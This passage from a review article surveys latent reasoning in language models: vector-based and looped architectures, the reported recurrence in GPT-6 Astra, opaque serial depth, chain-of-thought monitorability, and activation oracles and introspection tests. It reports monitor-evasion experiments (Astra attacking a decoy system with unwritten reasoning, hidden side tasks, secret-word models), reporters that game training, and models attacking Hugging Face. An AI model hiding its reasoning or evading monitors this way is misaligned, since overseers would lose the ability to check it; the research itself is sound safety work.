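Their explanation is that taking the remainder after dividing by 50 lets the model discard earlier information. Multiplying by 10 turns both 3 and 8 into 30, since 80 leaves a remainder of 30, so the earlier difference no longer matters. With 41, no multiplication in the task makes two different totals the same, so the model would have to keep track of the whole history. A missing step in the vectors can therefore mean that the model needs less information or that it has failed at the task, and neither possibility requires the vectors to hold content that humans can't describe.

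Larger models seem to depend less on their vectors. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied Coconut and CODI in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing all the vectors changed 10.7% of answers. Replacing them with the vectors from a different problem changed 2.5%, while doing the same with written steps changed 95%.

Chang and colleagues describe the vectors as faithful, compressed versions of the written steps and as transferable plans. The 2.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are transferable plans, because it suggests that the models took most of their answers from the question. Small edits to an early vector, chosen to favour a particular answer, still changed 21.5 to 24.1% of answers. This shows that the vectors can influence an answer, but not that they usually determine it. Edits based on the same findings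 raised accuracy on standard tests by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

Aswal and colleagues found a larger effect in GPT-2. Without the vectors, Coconut's arithmetic accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, and CODI's fell from 41.8% to 25.6%. But their control model, which had no feedback loop, produced readable intermediate results at least as often as CODI did, so these results aren't evidence of what the feedback loop contributes. They may still be real steps in both models.

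The studies agree that the vectors are almost unnecessary on logic puzzles, at least in models adapted from pretrained ones. They also agree that the vectors often contain intermediate results on short arithmetic problems, but disagree about how much those results affect the answer. Differences in model size, training and the method of intervention could all contribute to this disagreement, and no single experiment has separated their effects.

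### Longer problems and other kinds of training

The readable vectors come from small models solving short problems, and there are signs that the result weakens elsewhere. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved Coconut from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model, the share of correct answers with a verified trace fell by up to 49 points. CODI's share changed by no more than 8 points, so model size alone can't explain Coconut's drop.

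Models that reason in vectors do badly on problems that need long solutions. The solutions in GSM8k-Aug are bare equations of about 25 tokens. Yerram and colleagues also trained models on harder maths problems, with solutions of about 350 tokens written by an ordinary language model. On these problems, the best vector-based method reached only about 40% of the accuracy of a model that wrote out its steps. Researchers therefore don't yet have much successful long reasoning in vectors to interpret.

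The more important limit is that Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. The logit lens may decode a vector as 30 because training put that vector in the place of "10 × 3 = 30". A model that developed its own intermediate steps would be less likely to represent them in a form the logit lens can decode.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results without prescribing the steps, might encourage models to reason in vectors. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) took a chess model based on Qwen3-14B, replaced its written explanations with vectors in stages, as Coconut does, and then applied reinforcement learning. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%. But replacing the vectors with a single fixed vector, or with random noise of the same size, made no detectable difference before or after reinforcement learning. Setting them to zero cut legal moves to 9%, so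 the model needed a plausible input at those positions but not any particular content. The improvement seems to come from changes to the model's weights, and the vectors contain no chess reasoning that affects whether a move is legal.

Models that reason about images give similar results. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) replaced the vectors in four such models with uninformative ones, and accuracy stayed about the same. Vectors that don't affect the answer can't support the strong reading, even if they look strange through a lens.

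Some models learn to reason in vectors without written solutions. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes several methods, including PonderLM-2, that build this ability into pretraining without human annotation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the logit lens may not work on such models because their vectors are less closely connected to natural language. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small models from scratch, but these are only a partial test because the training still specified which category should come after each vector.

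None of these experiments tested a model that learned latent reasoning during general pretraining. Such a model would be relevant to the strong reading only if it did worse when researchers replaced its vectors, and many of the models tested so far did not.

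## Models that loop their layers, and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Coconut and CODI learned to reason in vectors from written solutions, which may be why researchers can read some of their steps. A looped model runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token, and it can learn to do this during ordinary pretraining, without needing such solutions. This technique, also called recurrent depth, became a public controversy in September 2026, when a news report said that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model.

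### How looping adds steps

A transformer with 20 layers normally takes 20 layer steps to produce a token. If 10 of its layers run four times each and the other 10 run once, it takes 10 × 4 + 10 = 50 steps. The model has the same number of weights, but it can do a calculation with two and a half times as many sequential steps before it outputs a token.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built the best-known open example, Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters and trained on 800 billion tokens. Its first two layers turn the input into vectors e. A block of four layers then starts from random vectors s₀ and repeatedly computes

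sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁),

so each loop receives both the input and the result of the previous loop. After the last loop, two more layers turn the result into scores for the next token. With 25 loops, that makes 2 + 4 × 25 + 2 = 104 layer steps. According to TRAILS's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, a republished Quanta article, Huginn stops looping when its vectors stop changing much. It ran about 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school maths.

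Huginn runs all its loops at one position in the text and then produces a token. A looped model can therefore still write a full chain of thought, with more computation behind each token. Some news coverage got this wrong, including Kahn's Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (2026), which describes the final answer as a looped model's only output in natural language. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical explanations of language models, points out that reusing layers does not suppress written reasoning. A model that does more computation per token may need to write less, as a larger model would.

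### Looking for steps inside the loops

If Huginn reasons step by step in its loops, intermediate results should appear there before final answers. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, telling the model to answer immediately. The 6 should have risen in the ranking of likely tokens before the 7. On 67 problems that Huginn got right, the intermediate result and the answer both rose quickly, with the answer generally ahead. Around the sixth loop, their order reversed in most examples. Huginn may have been revising its answer in light of the intermediate result, but Lu and colleagues left that question open.

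The readings also differed greatly between the logit lens and a "coda lens", which first passes the activation through Huginn's two final layers. At the last layer of the looped block, the logit lens returned words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens returned digits from the same activation. At the first layer, the logit lens returned mostly digits and the coda lens returned words such as "clarification". A researcher who used only one of these lenses could have mistaken ordinary arithmetic for content that nobody can describe.

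Extra loops barely improved Huginn's accuracy when it couldn't write out its steps. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, it scored 3.11% with 4 loops, 4.93% with 32 and no higher with 256. With written steps and 64 loops, it scored 24.87%, or 38.13% under more lenient marking. The republished Quanta article reports that Huginn scored about 28% on elementary maths, compared with 4% for a conventional model with twice as many parameters. Most of that 28% probably depended on written steps.

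These results don't show that looped models are unable to reason silently. Huginn answered only 19% of the short arithmetic problems correctly, so there was little successful reasoning to find. Lu and colleagues also made no interventions, so their results don't establish what the answers depended on.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) suggests one reason extra loops may stop helping. Many looped models settle into a constant cycle, in which each layer produces nearly the same vectors on every loop. Within each loop, the layers go through the same stages as all the layers of an ordinary model. A loop therefore seems more like another pass over the whole problem than one line of a written solution. Models that did not settle into a cycle failed when they ran for more loops than in training.

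### Measuring depth between readable tokens

The number of layer steps is a crude measure of silent reasoning, because one layer can do much more than another. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead measure opaque serial depth, the longest chain of basic operations that a model can run without passing through something people can read, such as a written token. Operations that can run at the same time don't lengthen the chain. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a circuit can add them in pairs, keep adding the results in pairs, and finish in three steps.

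Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on serial depth of 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Making ordinary transformers bigger therefore adds serial depth slowly, whereas each extra loop adds the full depth of the looped block. Serial depth can grow much further in designs that pass vectors from one token to the next without a readable step, because it increases with the length of the text.

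The measure depends on a judgement about what people can read. DiffusionGemma drafts a passage and refines it in many steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's bound at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if the intermediate states are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for making this judgement. A step counts as readable only if it outputs tokens whose meanings the model learned in pretraining from material people can understand, and if developers have not since repurposed those tokens for another kind of data. On this measure, depth in open models has mostly followed the number of layers and has grown slowly. Developers can calculate a model's depth before they train it, so the figure could inform the decision to build it. The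 figure is an upper limit on how much serial reasoning can happen without being written out in readable form. It doesn't measure whether the written reasoning is clear or honest, and it stays the same even if later training makes the chain of thought illegible.

Serial depth also doesn't measure the work a model does in parallel. If a model has to produce a row of dots before its answer, these filler tokens give it more positions at which to compute. But the dots carry no results from the top layer back to the bottom, so the longest chain of operations hardly changes. Filler tokens should therefore help mainly with problems whose parts can be computed in parallel.

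### What Astra can work out silently

The UK AI Security Institute measured silent reasoning by giving models competition maths problems and allowing no written steps. It reported each model's result as a time horizon, meaning how long humans take on problems that the model solves 50% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the horizon as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. Even a much lower horizon would put Astra far ahead of the small open models that struggled to find a birth year in two steps.

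Modest increases in depth could greatly lengthen the horizon. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay on an online forum, cites research on open models in which the horizon doubled with every 1.3-fold increase in layers. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six. But according to the essay, other differences between the models may have affected this estimate, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

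Astra still needs text for longer problems. In another test, OpenAI asked Astra, while it worked on software, to secretly solve maths problems that normally take it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions always detected this. The result suggests that Astra had to write the steps down. It is weaker evidence that a general-purpose monitor would catch any hidden task, because OpenAI set this one to look for irrelevant maths.

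### What The Information reported and what OpenAI confirmed

On September 1, 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the dispute, quotes its main claims. An anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development said that the model used recurrent depth and would therefore reveal less of its thinking. The Information added that this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought readable, and that the method resembled Geiping and colleagues' design.

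Many safety researchers reacted before they knew how much looping was involved. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, was also alarmed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

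A few hours after the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which dates from 2023. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping, which implies that Astra has some. But neither the system card's section on data and training nor Pachocki's September 6 essay on AI safety mentions looping.

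Pachocki's statement rules out the most extreme fears. If GPT-4 took 100 layer steps per token, Astra could take no more than 200, which is how many an 80-layer model would take if it ran 40 of its layers four times. Thomas Larsen, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, called the clarification "great news", and Neel Nanda wrote that twice GPT-4's depth did not worry him much. But OpenAI has not published the number of layers in either model, so outsiders can't check the ratio or work out the actual depth.

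Greenblatt's remaining concern was that OpenAI might be able to increase the depth easily. Developers fix the number of layers in an ordinary transformer before they train it, but they can sometimes run a looped model through more loops than it usually went through in training. It is not publicly known how many loops Astra uses, whether it would perform better with more, or whether its design makes a much deeper successor likely.

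Loop counts have not risen steadily across published models. Huginn averaged 32 loops in training. Ouro, a later model, used four, and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters, used two. These figures come from an AI-written literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, and the essay's author had not read most of the papers. They suggest that a few loops are currently more practical than dozens, but OpenAI may have found a better method.

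Researchers also disagree about how many serial operations a model could run without readable text before it became dangerous. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, once suggested that a model no longer relies mainly on text if it can run more than 100,000 serial operations without a readable step. Roger estimates that one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so the limit would allow 250 passes. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues count operations more finely, and if their bound for Gemma 3 27B is close to the model's true depth, nine passes would exceed the limit. A threshold is therefore of little use unless researchers agree on how to count operations. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, reports that experts on circuit complexity think a depth limit is useful only if it is very low.

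### Whether looping made Astra harder to monitor

OpenAI confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In its tests, a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answered questions about what Astra did, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. The monitor did worse with Astra, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and more often wrote almost nothing. Most of the gap disappeared when the chains were longer.

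Astra also has more control than Sol over what it writes. When its chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about the text, such as avoiding certain words, 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Some of the successful attacks then contained no written reasoning, but a monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every one.

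Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or to training that directly rewarded or penalised the chain of thought. Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons in *An Alien Mind* for a broader decline across models. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing.

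*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that general progress can't explain the whole change. Its author would have expected a silent maths horizon of 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's overall ability, but the measured horizon was 30.9 minutes. The estimate is informal, and contamination could account for some of the difference.

Korbak's evidence is also inconclusive. Across several generations of OpenAI models, control over the chain of thought rose together with the ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. But looping is one way to increase that ability, so it could still be a partial cause. A better test would compare Astra with a similar model that doesn't loop, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

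### The case for readable reasoning, and the replies

The fullest argument for preserving readable reasoning, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), predates the dispute. It distinguishes tasks that require a model to write out its steps from tasks where the model only tends to do so. In an ordinary transformer, a long enough series of steps has to pass through the written text, so if the most dangerous actions need long planning, some of that planning should be visible. Pretraining on human language also pushes models toward using words in roughly their usual sense.

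Korbak and colleagues list designs like Huginn among the threats to this arrangement. They recommend that developers consider monitorability when choosing an architecture, and suggest that developers record in the system card any decision to use one without a monitorable chain of thought. Pachocki co-wrote the paper. OpenAI published extensive monitorability tests for Astra, as the paper recommends, but did not explain how it had weighed the reported change in architecture.

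A common reply is that written reasoning is already incomplete, as the experiments with planted hints show. Korbak and colleagues accept this but argue that monitoring can still catch some misbehaviour. The hint experiments also provide little evidence about tasks that a model can't do without writing. Looping threatens the argument more seriously because it reduces the number of such tasks.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made the stronger objection that readable reasoning is too fragile to base long-term safety on. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful tool is worth keeping until something can replace it. Investigators had relied heavily on chains of thought after several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Achiam may be right about the long term, but that isn't a reason to make reasoning less readable now.

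The commercial argument for looping is that it saves computing power. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. But a 20-layer model that takes 50 layer steps needs roughly as much computation per token as a 50-layer model of the same width, although it has fewer weights to store. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) adds that each loop delays the next token and, in standard implementations, increases memory use. Looping saves computation only if the model learns more efficiently or needs to write fewer tokens. In the second case, the saving comes directly from writing less text that people can read.

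Finally, researchers might learn to read the activations well enough that they no longer need the text. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" predicted that monitors based on mechanistic interpretability would match or beat chain-of-thought monitoring within a year. Pachocki hopes to combine the two. Nanda, who works on such methods, considers the chain of thought the best tool available and disagrees that interpretability makes it dispensable. The conflicting lens readings from Huginn support Nanda's caution, at least for looped models.

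Alex Mallen, another critic of the reported design, expects models that can reason privately for long periods to develop concepts people don't understand. Mallen is predicting that the strong reading will hold for such models, and no published experiment on Huginn or Astra tests that prediction. Greenblatt doubts that interpretability will be ready within a year and is also uneasy about relying on one AI system to decode another's activations.

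## AI systems that explain other models' neurons and activations

Greenblatt's unease applies to a lot of current practice, because AI systems already write many of the descriptions that interpretability researchers use. The main reason is that there are too many features for people to label by hand. At a minute per feature, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 240 years to label the 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder. An interpreter model, an AI system that describes another model's features or activations in words, can label many features at once. It can also answer questions that nobody has built a probe for.

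However, a language model asked for an explanation will nearly always produce one. Some of these explanations are confabulations, meaning plausible statements that the activation or the text doesn't support. An interpreter is also an AI system, so it may mislead the people who rely on it.

### Labels for neurons and features

In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. GPT-4 read excerpts of text and a neuron's activity on each token, then wrote a short label for the neuron. In a second step, GPT-4 used the label, without the activity figures, to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. The label's score depended on how well the predicted activity correlated with the real activity.

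A label for a neuron can score well despite being wrong if it is tested on too few texts. Suppose a neuron's activity is 10 on "Toronto", 8 on "Montreal" and 0 on "banana" and "Tuesday". The label "Canadian cities" predicts 10, 10, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.99. But if the neuron's activity is also 0 on "Vancouver", where the label predicts 10, and 9 on "hockey", where the label predicts 0, the correlation across all six words is only 0.33.

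Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's labels more strictly. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on every text that refers to the concept it names and on no other text. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether the model uses them to represent those concepts. Even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates, and the interventions showed little or no causal effect. Huang and colleagues also question whether neurons are the right parts to label and whether ordinary language is a good medium for explaining them.

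Researchers now often label sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, but the labels still depend on which texts are chosen as examples. Ordinary examples misled even the people who labelled Haiku's addition features, and an interpreter model given the same examples has no better evidence.

### Asking questions about an activation

A label describes what a feature generally responds to, but a safety researcher may want to know what a model is representing at a particular moment. One early method, Patchscopes, copies an activation into a model while the model processes a question about what the activation means. The model has not been trained to read activations supplied this way, so its answers are often poor.

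LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains an interpreter model to answer questions about a target model's activations. According to Barez and colleagues, a commercial language model first writes an instruction for the target, along with a question and answer about it. For example, the instruction might be to talk like a pirate, and the question might be about the assistant's tone. Researchers run the target on the instruction, record its activations, and train the interpreter, usually a copy of the target, to answer the question from those activations without seeing the instruction.

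Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened this training to produce interpreters that can answer almost any question. An oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each recorded activation, followed by a question such as whether the text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

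h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

The scaling makes the added vector as long as h, so the oracle can take activations from different layers without further adjustment.

The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions, as in LatentQA, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the largest group, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones. These examples need no human labels, so researchers can make as many as they like from ordinary text. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one GPU.

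In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Given activations from a conversation that didn't contain the word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The test was demanding because the oracle had never trained on activations from models altered in this way. But its answers don't show how it reached them, and it often guesses wrong without expressing doubt.

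### Whether the answer comes from the activation

Suppose a target model processes the words "United States", and an interpreter, given the activation, correctly outputs that the country's currency is the dollar. The activation may already represent the dollar, and the interpreter may have decoded it. Or the activation may represent only "United States", and the interpreter may have added "dollar" from what it learned in training. The answer reveals what the target represented beyond the words in its prompt only in the first case.

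In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) designed tests to separate these possibilities. They define privileged information as information available from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. They began with questions that earlier papers had used as evidence for such methods, in six categories such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. An interpreter trained on LatentQA answered from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and an ordinary copy of Llama answered from the text alone. Both were right 64% of the time on average, while Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model was right 68% of the time and the trained interpreter 61%.

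The interpreter in this experiment never saw the text, so it must have got information from the activations. Li and colleagues tested whether the text itself was recoverable by training another model to reconstruct the input from one layer's activations. They then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama, which again answered correctly 64% of the time on average. An interpreter can therefore score well on these questions by working out what the prompt said and answering it like any other question.

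These results are stronger evidence against the questions than against the interpreters, because an interpreter could still read privileged information when a question requires it. To test this, the researchers trained a target model on biographies of invented people, which gave it knowledge that no other model had. Each person had a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. The researchers then gave the interpreter the target's activations from prompts that mentioned only a person's name.

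When the attributes followed cultural stereotypes about names, the trained interpreter got 72% of the countries right. After the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target model on them, the interpreter got 3% right. Its answers matched the stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned, so it had probably been guessing from the names. When both the names and the attributes were made-up words, it got nothing right in any category.

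The researchers then varied which of the two models had learned the made-up facts. The averages below cover all six attributes and the interpreter trained on LatentQA:

| Which model had learned the facts | Interpreter's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the target | 0% |
| Both | 24% |
| Only the interpreter | 27% |

If the interpreter were reporting what the target knew, the last figure should be no better than guessing. But the interpreter did about as well whether or not the target knew the facts. The comparison is rough because the last two rows come from a version of the test with at most ten possible answers per attribute, where guessing alone would get some right. A probe trained on the target's activations also averaged only 25%, so the activations may have contained little about these facts, which could partly explain the zero in the first row.

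Interpreters currently work best on models that are nearly identical to them, but the knowledge they share with those models can inflate their scores. Using an interpreter from a different model family might prevent this, but when Li and colleagues trained Ministral to interpret Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 20% on the original six categories.

### Replies and stricter tests

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled attributes, using a dataset they rebuilt from the published description. With the full training set, oracles for three open models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, versus about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The oracles had not learned the invented facts, so these scores suggest that interpreters can read some privileged information, though not reliably.

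*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers a further reply, using a related kind of interpreter. Three versions of one model, each trained to hint at a different secret word, processed identical text. The interpreter gave a different answer for each version, whereas one that only reconstructed the text would have given the same answer each time.

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested whether an oracle can detect differences in a model's state when the text is identical. They gave Qwen3-32B problems that were either complete or lacked a necessary fact, such as the length of a swimming pool. They found 54 neutral passages, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in the model's reasoning about either version. The model should be in a different state when it lacks the fact, but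 the oracle gave the same classification for 53 of the 54 passages and never identified the missing fact.

The oracle did badly on other tasks where nearby text doesn't help. When Jakkli and colleagues asked it to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem, it kept returning numbers such as 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8369. On a varied set of problems, about half of its descriptions of the model's reasoning were too vague to be useful. It did better when the researchers steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, detecting the change before it was visible in the text.

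The researchers also tested the oracle on subjects that Qwen censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle's answers included censored facts, but sometimes included more of them when it received no activations. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it had inherited the facts, and the fine-tuning had apparently weakened the censorship. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version, recommends that researchers routinely check an oracle's answers without activations.

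Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute some of the poor results to how researchers scored the answers. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "no" to everything. On one test of whether a model was just agreeing with its user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, but the relative scores it gave to "yes" and "no" separated the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83. Scoring doesn't explain all of the earlier failures, because Jakkli and colleagues had already used AUC in their own test for such agreement and found only 0.60.

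Bauer and colleagues also improved the oracle's training. Another AI system split the target model's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer them from activations recorded during the first part. This and other changes raised the oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance.

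The new oracles still confabulate often. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep only those that mostly agree. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Requiring at least 8 of 10 samples to agree raised accuracy to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the cases. An oracle can also repeat the same confabulation, as the one that kept answering 10 and 12 did, so agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Bauer and colleagues expect more from natural language autoencoders, which test a description by using it to rebuild the activation.

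### Two translators with the same score

Better training data may not be enough, for a reason given in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) before any of these interpreters existed. The paper describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, works out what will happen if the system takes certain actions and predicts what a camera will show. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

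People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer. They hope to get a direct translator, which converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. But they could also get a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. These four cases show the difference:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Is the diamond there? | What people would answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
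|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty stand | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photo of it over the lens, with the tape visible | An obvious photo | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake video | The diamond | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Training can use only the first three cases, because people can't label the last one correctly. Both reporters answer those three perfectly, so training doesn't favour either one, no matter how many similar cases it includes. If the last case were added with the answer people would give, training would favour the human simulator.

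Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case. They argue that a perfect score on checkable cases can't rule out a human simulator, not that training will produce one. One way to try to discourage human simulators is to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator needs only the video and the planned actions. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could get around this. It could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that would fit the video, then answer as if that situation were real. Its answers would then depend on the internal state without reporting what that state means.

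The interpreters that Li and colleagues tested have a similar weakness. An interpreter can reconstruct the prompt and answer from general knowledge, which works well whenever the target model's knowledge is ordinary. Researchers can detect this by using invented people and secret words to test for facts that the target has learned but the prompt doesn't reveal. These tests are the best available, but they show only that an interpreter can report the kinds of facts researchers plant, not that it would report something researchers don't know.

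The argument also bears on the strong reading. Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose a question about a diamond, which people understand well. If part of the predictor's state had no counterpart in human thought, even a direct translator could not describe it accurately, but an interpreter trained always to answer would probably still produce a fluent sentence.

### Asking a model about itself

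A model could also interpret its own activations. The interpreter and target would then have the same knowledge, but models can be wrong about themselves, as Claude was when it explained how it adds numbers. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, checked such reports by first inserting a known concept into the activations.

Lindsey used concept vectors like those in the J-space study. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added the vector for a concept such as "bread" while the model was answering. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one.

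Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, and wasn't inferred from the model's own earlier words. The model must also represent the fact that it is having the thought, rather than just being more likely to say "bread". The experiment doesn't test this last condition directly, but the yes-or-no question provides indirect evidence, because being more likely to say "bread" would not by itself make the model answer "yes". The same injections also didn't make Claude answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

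In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's previous answer and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the word's concept into Claude's activations from before that answer, Claude tended to say it had meant the word and give a reason. Claude's report about its intentions therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, and researchers could make the report false by changing that state.

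Later studies suggest that models are better at detecting an injection than at naming the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections but correctly named only 13.9%. Of its wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple". The wrong answers were mostly common, concrete words, whereas a model that could partly read the injected concept should have given answers related to it.

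The detection is not fully reliable either. With one injection setting, Qwen also agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It agreed more often when asked the real question at that setting, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is genuine.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. Some features late in the network make the model answer "no" by default. An injection activates earlier features that inhibit them, which allows a "yes". Naming the concept depends on mostly different parts of the network. Refusal training seems to suppress some of this ability. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false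 alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly found that open models can score "yes" higher after an injection while still writing that they detect nothing.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as introspection. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, summarises the main objection, which is that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from an odd change to their input, so they may only be detecting that something is unusual. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change is introspection if the report depends on that change and isn't just a direct translation of it into an answer.

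In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations at one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence it was. By the end of pretraining, the model was right 89.6% of the time. But a simple probe could find the sentence with 98.3% accuracy early in training, when the model was still guessing, and with 37.2% accuracy before any training, compared with about 11% by chance. The alteration evidently leaves an obvious trace. A model's success at finding it is therefore weak evidence that the model could report the steps of its reasoning, which would matter more for interpretability.

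In a smaller experiment that is especially relevant to the strong reading, Lindsey injected random vectors with no known meaning into Claude's activations. Claude noticed some of the strongest ones and named things such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania", with no apparent pattern. If a model used a concept that people have no word for, its description might look just like this, so a confident answer wouldn't show that the concept can be described.

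### New words for a model's concepts

Another response to missing words is to invent them. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt argues that existing human languages are inadequate for the concepts that models learn, and that people should add new words for them.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT. Each new word's vector started as a copy of an unrelated existing word's vector. The researchers trained only the new vectors, using examples such as a request for "a ___ answer" followed by a one-sentence reply. After training, they asked Gemma what the new words meant. Without having seen a definition, it described a word trained on wrong answers as meaning a complete lack of understanding of the prompt.

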